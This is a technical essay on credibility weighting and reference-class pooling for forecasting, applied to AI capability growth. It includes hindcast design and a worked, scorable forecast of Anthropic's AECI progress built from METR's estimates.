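In *Forecasting Analogous Time Series*, Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula (2001) describe a method closely related to credibility weighting. It fits one model to a group of similar series, such as sales of related products, and another to the target series, then averages the two sets of parameters with weights estimated from the data. They report that pooling suits volatile series and those with outliers, and that simple pooling methods are more accurate than complex ones. They advise forecasters to intervene by hand when there are few series or when patterns change often. AI developers' records are noisy enough to favour pooling, but they are few and change fast, so an automatic weight would need checking.

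Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, pooled sales records from dissimilar new products. They used the Bass model, in which a new product's sales depend on market size, how readily "innovators" buy unprompted, and how strongly "imitators" respond to earlier buyers. Before launch, the forecast for a new product comes entirely from the other products. It then adjusts as the product's own sales data arrive, much as the credibility weight Z rises with a longer record. The method is most useful early, because some other methods give reasonable forecasts only after the sales curve's inflection point. A new AI developer with two or three models also has little data of its own, but there is no agreed curve for AI capability.

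Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, tested the extreme case in which the new product has no record, so Z is zero. They forecast sales of 21 products, including smartphones and digital cameras, using the innovator and imitator parameters from 23 earlier American electronics products launched before 1995. The errors below are average misses over 210 yearly figures, as a percentage of a product's average yearly sales.

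| Source of the parameters | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own sales, in hindsight | 13.7% |
| The best single earlier product, chosen in hindsight | 30.1% |
| All 23 earlier products | 53.3% |
| The five most similar | 53.4% |
| A regression on product features | 53.8% |
| The three most similar | 59.4% |
| The single most similar | 64.9% |
| One picked at random | 69.3% |
| Averages from two published studies | 69.0% and 103.1% |

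Goodwin and colleagues judged similarity on 13 features, such as price and portability, but forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly more accurate than those based on a random one. The number of products used affected accuracy more, though most of the gain came from the first five or six.

If products are independent draws with between-member variance τ², the average of k of them predicts a new one with an expected squared error of τ²(1 + 1/k), so the gains level off as k grows. Averaging five products instead of one gives about 80% of the reduction in typical error that averaging all 23 would give. Five AI developers might therefore be enough for a usable reference mean, though they are far too few to measure τ².

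Adding more old products to the data couldn't remove an error they all shared. The newer products had a stronger imitation effect than the old ones, and the regression forecasts underestimated it by 0.26 on average, on a scale where most values lay between 0 and 1. Similarly, if AI is now speeding up AI research, trends from before the speedup will underestimate every developer's progress.

### Borrowing a population's mortality trend

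In *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory*, Lindholm and Pittarello (2026) tested a blend that uses the target's own record. They simulated three groups from Italian mortality data. In each birth cohort, 94,500 people followed the national death rates, 5,000 had 20–30% lower odds of dying, and 500 had 20–30% higher odds.

The paper compares four forecasts for each group:

- the trend for the whole population
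- that trend multiplied by the group's own past ratio to it
- a separate trend fitted only to the group
- a credibility blend of the first two

Lindholm and Pittarello scored one-year forecasts for six successive years in 30 simulated data sets. At younger ages, where deaths are rare, the blend was about as accurate as the population trend. At older ages, the scaled trend was more accurate than the population trend, and the blend was about as accurate as the scaled trend. In the group of 500, the blend moved gradually from the population trend to the scaled trend as age increased. The scaled trend was also more accurate than the separate trend at most ages, because the small groups had too few deaths to support a trend of their own.

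A capability forecaster could apply this method by estimating a developer's growth as a multiple of the industry's, which takes less data than estimating a separate trend. But the simulation kept each group's ratio constant over time, which made the method's central assumption true. That assumption would fail if a developer automated its research before its competitors did.

The study also shows how noisy an estimated variance can be. Lindholm and Pittarello estimate τ² for each group from that group's own gap with the population. For ages 40 to 60 in the smallest group, the estimate was close to 25%, but the simulated differences imply about 6%.

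### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists often find that a plain average of several forecasts beats a combination with estimated weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Stock and Watson found in 2004 that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) compared ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, and few beat equal weights for economic growth or unemployment.

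Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to error in the estimated weights. The usual proof that optimal weights are best treats them as known. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive what happens when they aren't. If the estimated weight is independent of the two forecasts, the combination's squared error rises by

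variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

Equal weights avoid this penalty because they don't have to be estimated, but they lose accuracy if the best weight is far from one half. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the possible gain from using the best weights instead of equal ones is often too small to offset estimation error.

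Claeskens and colleagues measured both effects in a simulation with two forecasts and 30 past observations. When the best weight was near one half, estimating it raised the error variance by 3–4%. When it was far from one half, estimating it cut the variance by up to about 15%. A simpler estimate that left out the correlation between the two forecasts' errors was at most about 1% worse than equal weights in the first case and kept most of the gain in the second. The basic credibility weight also leaves out that correlation.

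The same trade-off applies to credibility weighting. Equal weights are more accurate when the typical error in Z is larger than the distance between the best Z and one half. In the five-technology example, the best Z is 0.75, so estimating Z improves on equal weights only if the typical error is below about 0.25. The table shows how many past technologies are needed to reach that precision, assuming normal distributions and a known reference mean. Equal weights and the developer trend alone both have a squared error of 0.060.

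| Past technologies used to estimate τ² | Typical error in Z | Mean squared error of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.057 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.053 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.045 |

With five technologies, the estimated weight does slightly worse than no blending. These figures use the plain estimate of τ², set to zero when negative. Efron and Morris's rule pulls less strongly towards the mean when there are few cases, so it still had an expected gain with six.

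However, equal weights aren't a safe default. For the six Claude models fitted earlier, with τ assumed to be 0.1 units a year, Z was 0.94, so equal weights would have about four times the squared error of the developer trend alone. They make sense only when the two sources are about equally reliable, or when the forecaster can't tell which is better.

No choice of weights helps much when every forecast misses in the same direction. Hendry and Clements (2002) point out that this usually happens after an unexpected break in a series. If AI progress suddenly accelerated, the developer trend and the reference mean would probably both be too low, and so would any average of them.

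### Models that pool across AI developers

A forecaster could estimate all the developers' trends together in a hierarchical model, where their growth rates share a mean and a between-member variance. This applies credibility weighting with each developer as the target in turn.

The Epoch index puts many developers' models on one scale, but it doesn't pool the developers' growth rates. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up fell when METR included other developers' models, so the amount of pooling matters, but that comparison doesn't show which estimate predicts better.

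*In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network for insurance pricing that learns how much weight to give to similar policies. On French motor insurance data, it made more accurate predictions than a version without that information. It was also tested on categories that were not in the training data, such as a new car brand. The equivalent for AI would be forecasting the capabilities of a developer absent from the training data. But a network needs a large portfolio to learn which policies are relevant, and there are too few AI developers to learn from in the same way.

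Out-of-sample results for a pooled AI model can also mislead if the test hides the wrong data. A model might accurately fill in a random tenth of the benchmark scores after a researcher removes them. But most of those scores would fall between earlier and later scores from the same developer, which makes filling them in much easier than forecasting. A relevant test hides all scores after a certain date.

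### Setting up a hindcast

Earlier hindcasts of technology costs tested trend lines. A hindcast of credibility weighting also has to test the weight, so the forecaster must reconstruct every input using only the data available at each past date.

1. Choose the developers, cut-off dates and horizon before calculating any errors. A reasonable design would use a cut-off every three months from January 2024 to October 2025 and forecast one year ahead.
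2. For each cut-off, collect only the models released and the scores published by that date. If the capability measure is a fitted index, refit it with those scores.
3. Fit the tested developer's trend and its sampling variance, using a window and a minimum number of models chosen in advance.
4. Calculate m and τ² from the other members of the reference class. Leave out the tested developer completely, including its later models.
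5. Make all the forecasts from the same starting level, so that they differ only in growth.
6. Score them, then move to the next developer or date.

Leaving out the tested developer in step 4 matters most when the class is small. If a fast developer is one of five members, including it raises both the class mean and the spread, so a forecast based on the class seems to predict a result that was already in its data.

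The test should compare five forecasts:

| Forecast | Growth rate it uses | What a win would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trend | The developer's own slope, b | Other cases add little or mislead |
| Reference mean | The average of the other members, m | The developer's record is mostly noise |
| All-developer trend | One line through the best models from any developer | The industry is a better guide than its parts |
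| Equal weights | Half b and half m | Both sources help, but estimating Z doesn't |
| Credibility blend | Zb + (1 − Z)m | The estimated weight is worth having |

The all-developer trend can differ from the average of the developers' own trends. If a newcomer overtakes the leader, the frontier switches to the newcomer and can rise faster than the old leader's trend. The all-developer trend also includes the tested developer's models, but only those released before the cut-off.

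### Scoring growth rates and intervals

Squared error in the yearly growth rate is the natural main score, because the credibility formula minimises it. One large miss can dominate the total, so the forecaster should also report the typical absolute error and in how many cases the blend beat the developer trend. On a scale like the AECI, results in points a year are easier to interpret than percentages.

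Interval forecasts need a separate test because a method can have small errors and still be overconfident. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) note in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* that prediction intervals rarely appear in the literature on new products, a related field.

The interval must allow for noise in the measured outcome as well as in the forecast. In the five-technology example, the blend's expected squared error is 0.045, which gives an 80% interval of ±0.27 doublings a year for the true growth rate. If the measured growth rate differs from the true one by noise with a variance of 0.06, the 80% interval for the measured rate should be ±0.42. The ±0.27 interval would contain the measured rate only about 60% of the time, even if every assumption were correct.

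Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. It should be close to 80% for 80% intervals, but a forecaster could achieve that by making some intervals far too wide and others too narrow. A better score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the standard penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. An interval of 1.0 to 2.0 with an outcome of 2.1 therefore scores 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.

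### How later knowledge gets into a hindcast

Benchmarks and capability indexes change over time, so today's figures for old models contain information that nobody had when those models came out. For example, a hindcast with a 2025 cut-off that used figures from METR's revised tasks would give the forecaster a faster trend than anyone had measured at the time.

If the forecast uses the old figures and the outcome uses the new ones, the gap between METR's two trends since 2023 would count as forecast error, although it comes from a change in the tasks. That gap is about 0.6 doublings a year, or a factor of about 1.5 over one year. The forecaster should score the later models on the old tasks where those tasks are still hard enough. Otherwise, models tested on both versions can help convert one scale to the other.

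Even an unchanged benchmark can make a trend look too reliable. Suppose half the developer trend's squared error comes from benchmarks that exaggerate progress, and the exaggeration continues through the test year. Because it raises the forecast and the measured outcome equally, the hindcast would show only half the trend's true squared error, and the forecaster would give the trend too much weight (Z).

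Goodwin and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated each new product's market size from its later sales, which no forecaster would have had at launch. Every method used the same estimates, so the comparison between methods is probably more reliable than the absolute errors, which may be too small.

The choice of developers can also leak information. A list of the leading developers of 2026 excludes those that were promising in 2024 and then fell behind, so testing on it would favour the highest forecast. The forecaster should choose developers by a rule that someone could have applied at the cut-off, such as including every developer with at least three frontier models by then.

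Running the hindcast twice, once with archived scores and once with current ones, would show how much revisions to the scores affect the result. In both runs, though, the researcher would already know what happened. Someone who knows that progress sped up may choose a short window without realizing that this knowledge influenced the choice.

### Forty forecasts may be worth only five

The design above produces eight forecasts for each of five developers, or 40 in total. These provide less evidence than 40 independent forecasts would, because their outcome periods overlap. For example, forecasts from January 2024 and April 2024 share nine months. The eight outcome periods together span less than three years, so they contain only two or three separate years of outcomes.

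Developers' errors are related as well. If n results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, five developers count as 1.7. Two or three separate years then supply between three and five independent results, not 40.

More frequent cut-offs would make the average error slightly more precise but would not add new years of data. Shorter horizons would add separate periods, but growth over three months is very noisy and may reflect only one new model. The forecaster should treat each period, with all its developers, as a single unit when calculating uncertainty, to avoid overstating the evidence.

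Coverage is especially hard to judge from five results. If 80% intervals are correct, all five outcomes will fall inside them about a third of the time. Intervals that contain the outcome only half the time would still contain at least four of the five in 19% of tests.

### What size of improvement a test could detect

A blend that removes a quarter of the squared error would be useful, but proving it takes a lot of data. The relevant quantity is the difference between the two methods' squared errors in each case. Under the credibility model with normal distributions and the best weight, that difference has an average of (1 − Z)s² and a variance of 2(1 − Z²)s⁴. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard 5% test, the number of independent forecasts needed is roughly

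15.7 × (1 + Z) / (1 − Z)

The last column of the table allows for a measured outcome as noisy as the developer trend.

| Best Z | Reduction in squared error | Forecasts needed, outcome known exactly | Forecasts needed, noisy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 26 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 110 | 235 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 298 | 612 |

Even if the reference class predicted growth perfectly, detecting the improvement from blending would take about 16 independent forecasts. A test with three to five therefore can't reliably detect an improvement of any size. These calculations are approximate, particularly for small numbers of forecasts, because squared errors are far from normally distributed.

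A lack of significant improvement would then be very weak evidence against the blend. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) makes a similar point about economics, where common tests for comparing forecast combinations can have low power and so favour the simpler method. It attributes the low power partly to how forecasters estimate the weights, and finds that estimating them more efficiently, where feasible, avoids the loss.

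Serious harm from blending is easier to detect than benefit. If all the tested developers had a misfit of 2 doublings a year and the forecaster kept Z at 0.75, about six independent forecasts would reveal the harm, provided the outcomes were known exactly. A small hindcast is therefore a reasonable way to check for a reference class that would make forecasts much worse.

Hindcasts of past technologies could provide a larger test. Even if errors for the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data were independent, the hindcasts could detect only a reduction in error of about half or more. They would test whether blending works for technologies in general, so a forecaster would still have to argue that AI developers are similar enough for the result to apply.

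Forecasts published now and scored later would avoid leaked knowledge altogether. But if developers' results had a correlation of 0.5, five developers would add the equivalent of only 1.7 independent results a year, so collecting 16 would take nearly ten years.

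## A worked forecast for one developer

METR's estimate for Anthropic contains enough numbers to work through the whole method. The goal is to forecast how fast Anthropic's AECI scores will rise over the next twelve months, as a multiple of their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple of 1 would mean a return to that earlier pace. The calculations use natural logarithms.

### The inputs

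METR estimates the multiple since October 2025 at 1.9, which is 0.64 on the log scale. Its published 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of 0.16 on that scale.

The reference class consists of past forecasts that assumed an earlier trend would continue. A trend that continued exactly has an error of 0, which is a multiple of 1. The values for the average error, m, and the standard deviation of the true errors, τ, are assumptions:

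- m = 0
- τ = 0.30

Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias in trend forecasts up to 11 years ahead, which gives some support for an average of zero. The support for a spread of 0.30 is weaker. That spread implies that about two thirds of past technologies grew at between 0.74 and 1.35 times their earlier pace. Kott and Perconti's reported success rates suggest a spread of about 0.6, though that figure is probably too high.

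AI's own history suggests that a τ of 0.30 may be too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that value implies that growth should double in only about 1% of cases. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread with comments added since METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the change to OpenAI, whose growth rate roughly doubled while Anthropic's didn't change. With τ at 0.60, growth would double in about 12% of cases.

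### The calculation

The credibility weight is

Z = 0.30² / (0.30² + 0.16²) = 0.78

and the forecast follows from it:

log of the multiple = 0.78 × 0.64 + 0.22 × 0 = 0.50

multiple = e^0.50 = 1.65

This treats 0.16 as the whole error in METR's estimate, but the estimate also depends on choices made in the analysis. According to Brinsa, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

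If we read 1.1 to 2.9 as a 95% range, the analysis choices have a standard error of (ln 2.9 − ln 1.1) / 3.92 = 0.25. Adding the noise in the scores gives

√(0.16² + 0.25²) = 0.30

The two standard deviations, s and τ, are now equal, so Z is 0.50. The log of the multiple is 0.32, and the forecast falls to 1.38. Treating every value between 1.1 and 2.9 as equally likely, which gave a standard error of 0.32 earlier, would lower the forecast further, to 1.35.

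The forecast of 1.38 is lower than the measured rate of 1.9 because a true rate well below 1.9 could easily produce that measurement. It doesn't mean that Anthropic is about to slow down.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table shows the forecast for three values of τ, with the credibility weight in brackets.

| τ | Standard error 0.16 | Standard error 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.35 (Z = 0.47) | 1.14 (Z = 0.20) |
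| 0.30 | 1.65 (Z = 0.78) | 1.38 (Z = 0.50) |
| 0.60 | 1.82 (Z = 0.93) | 1.67 (Z = 0.80) |

The forecasts run from 1.14 to 1.82, although every cell starts from the same 1.9. The 1.35 in the top row is hard to defend because, with τ at 0.15 and a standard error of 0.16, METR's estimate would be 2.9 standard deviations from the reference mean, a clear sign that the two sources conflict. At τ = 0.30, the gap is 1.9 standard deviations with the smaller standard error and 1.5 with the larger one, both below the usual threshold of 1.96.

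A forecaster who can't choose between the three values of τ can start with equal probabilities and update them on METR's estimate. With the larger standard error, the probabilities become 22%, 35% and 43%, from the smallest τ to the largest. The average weight is 0.56 and the forecast is 1.44.

The forecast also depends on the reference mean. Suppose the class contained only two other AI developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's growth roughly doubled in 2024, an error of 0.69, and Google DeepMind's index rose steadily, an error of about 0. The mean error would be 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.49, giving a forecast of 1.75 with the larger standard error. Two developers are far too few for a reliable mean or spread, and OpenAI comes to mind partly because its growth sped up. But the calculation shows that much of the gap between 1.38 and 1.9 comes from assuming that trends usually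 continue.

Changing the developer input can lower the forecast instead. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to refit METR's chart with a one-time jump when Mythos Preview arrived. In that fit, growth after the jump was 1.63 times the pace before it, or 1.69 times if the faster growth began ten weeks later. An input of 1.63 would lower the forecast from 1.38 to 1.28, but dprkay guesses that the multiple was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about 2.

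### Is the blend likely to be better than 1.9?

Blending gives a smaller average error than the developer trend alone only if the squared misfit is below s² + 2τ². At τ = 0.30, the break-even misfit is 0.45 with the smaller standard error and 0.52 with the larger one. These correspond to true multiples of about 1.57 and 1.68.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is above both. If the true multiple is 1.9, the blend's mean squared error is about 40% higher than the developer trend's with either standard error. If the true multiple is 1.4, the blend's mean squared error is 18% lower with the smaller standard error and 44% lower with the larger one.

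Since nobody knows the true multiple, the forecaster needs to estimate the probability that it is above the break-even point. That probability depends heavily on whether Anthropic belongs in the reference class.

| | Standard error 0.16 | Standard error 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended forecast | 1.65 | 1.38 |
| Break-even multiple | 1.57 | 1.68 |
| Chance of a higher true multiple, from METR's estimate alone | 88% | 66% |
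| The same chance if Anthropic is an ordinary member of the class | 63% | 17% |

With the smaller standard error, the blended forecast is above the break-even point. Blending can still improve this forecast, because the break-even rule averages over every estimate METR might have produced for a given true rate, including low ones that blending would have pulled too far down. The forecaster has only one estimate, and it is high. Given that estimate, the blended 1.65 is closer to the truth than the unblended 1.9 if the true multiple is below 1.77, which has a 69% chance if Anthropic is an ordinary member of the class.

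So the break-even rule doesn't help a forecaster who doubts the reference class. Someone who thinks automated research makes Anthropic's progress unlike that of any past technology should expect blending to make the forecast worse. A compromise is to limit the class's effect on the estimate to half a standard error, which gives 1.64 instead of 1.38.

The formula also leaves out the redacted evidence behind METR's overall judgment of about 2. Readers who trust that judgment have a reason to use a smaller standard error and a higher weight.

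The final forecast below still starts from 1.38. The larger standard error is more realistic, and raising τ because the answer looks low would defeat the purpose of choosing τ before seeing the answer.

### From a growth rate to a range of outcomes

Even if the forecaster's assumptions are right, three things could make next year's measured growth differ from 1.38 times the old pace.

The current rate is still uncertain after blending. The log multiple has a variance of Zs² = 0.50 × 0.09 = 0.045, or a standard deviation of 0.21, so the 80% range for the underlying rate is 1.05 to 1.81.

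**Ordinary variation over the year.** The difference between two AECI scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. dprkay puts the current trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times the old pace, so the old pace was about 15.3 points a year. Growth at 1.38 times the old pace is about 21 points over the year, so noise in the scores adds a standard deviation of about 0.14 (2.9 / 21).

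Progress also varies from year to year, even when a developer's underlying rate doesn't change. The standard deviation of 0.20 for this variation is an assumption. The six early Claude models scattered around their trend line by about 11% of a year's growth, while the yearly changes in the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied varied by about three quarters of their growth rate.

**Breaks in the trend.** Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the announcement by chief executive Dario Amodei, who said no safety incident had prompted the delay. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the year's growth would fall by about 12%, lowering the forecast from 1.38 to 1.22.

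The real effect is probably much smaller because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If it did so throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later in Lifland's model.

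Longer interruptions are possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself, though he thinks pausing development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. At 1.38 times the old pace, growth would have to stop for about 14 weeks to bring the year's total down to what the old pace would have produced.

Growth could also speed up again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that faster research could produce better AI researchers, which would speed up research further. Computing power also drives progress and hasn't sped up in the same way, so Cotra estimates that AI must now be making human researchers roughly ten times as productive to double the overall pace.

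Cotra's argument also implies that growth could slow. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the faster pace. If that help levelled off, growth would fall back. nostalgebraist describes a third possibility, that Anthropic is going through the same acceleration OpenAI had in 2024, only later. OpenAI's growth stayed roughly steady at its new rate afterwards. If Anthropic's did the same, 1.9 would be a better guide to next year than either a return to the old pace or continued acceleration.

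To account for breaks in the trend, suppose there is a 10% chance of an interruption that loses three months of progress, which would multiply the year's growth by 0.75, and a 15% chance that the pace doubles halfway through the year, which would multiply it by 1.5. Both probabilities are judgments.

| What the range includes | 80% range for the multiple |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the current rate | 1.05 to 1.81 |
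| The same, plus ordinary variation | 0.91 to 2.09 |
| The same, plus possible breaks | 0.89 to 2.29 |

Breaks raise the top of the range more than they lower the bottom, and they move the median from 1.38 to 1.41. The range still depends on fixed values of m and τ, so a forecaster who doubts those values should widen it.

### A forecast that readers can score

Between December 5, 2026 and December 5, 2027, Anthropic's frontier will improve at 1.4 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with an 80% range of 0.9 to 2.3. That is about 21 AECI points a year, with a range of 14 to 35. Growth has a 17% chance of falling below the old pace of 15.3 points a year and a 21% chance of reaching at least 29 points a year, the pace METR measured.

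The rules for scoring it are:

1. Take the highest-scoring Claude models that Anthropic has released by the start date and by the end date.
2. Use AECI scores for both from the same refit of the index.
3. Divide the difference in scores by the number of years between the two release dates.
4. Keep the old pace fixed at 15.3 points a year, even if Anthropic later revises it. If a refit changes the scale of the index, convert the old pace to the new scale.

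The starting model will probably be Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and identified the version it tested as "Model 3 Early" in the assessment of Anthropic. Outsiders can therefore link METR's chart to Anthropic's published scores.

Release dates are easy to check but can be misleading. If Anthropic took a month longer to release the final model, measured growth would be about 8% lower even if the research were unchanged. METR had access to a better date, the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic publishes those dates, a second score should use them.

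If Anthropic stops publishing AECI scores, the forecaster can apply the 1.4 multiple to the company's trend on Epoch's public index, calculating the old pace from the same index. nostalgebraist says Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible there too.

On the log scale, a result below about 25 points a year would be closer to the blended forecast, and a higher one would be closer to 1.9. But one year of data can't show which method is better, because ordinary variation alone could put the result on the wrong side of that threshold.

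### What would change the weight

A narrower range of plausible analyses would most increase how much the forecaster should trust Anthropic's own trend. If benchmarks with well-measured difficulty cut the total standard error from 0.30 to 0.20, Z would rise to 0.69 and the forecast to 1.56, even if the estimate stayed at 1.9. New models alone would help less, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly too easy for them, according to Bot Mutiny.

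Anthropic's pretraining loss offers a partial check on the AECI. Kaplan explains that this loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. If the loss also began to improve faster, distorted benchmarks would be a less likely explanation for the 1.9. Otherwise, the acceleration could still be real but come from that later stage.

Evidence about other developers would change τ and m. Several more cases in which growth doubled would justify a larger τ, and a τ of 0.60 would give Anthropic's record a weight of 0.80. If they all moved in the same direction, the reference mean, m, should rise too. If most developers kept to their earlier trends, a smaller τ would be reasonable, and Anthropic's record would get less weight.

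A long training pause, by contrast, would directly lower the forecast for the year. Z should stay the same, because the pause would provide little evidence about how accurately METR had measured Anthropic's earlier growth.
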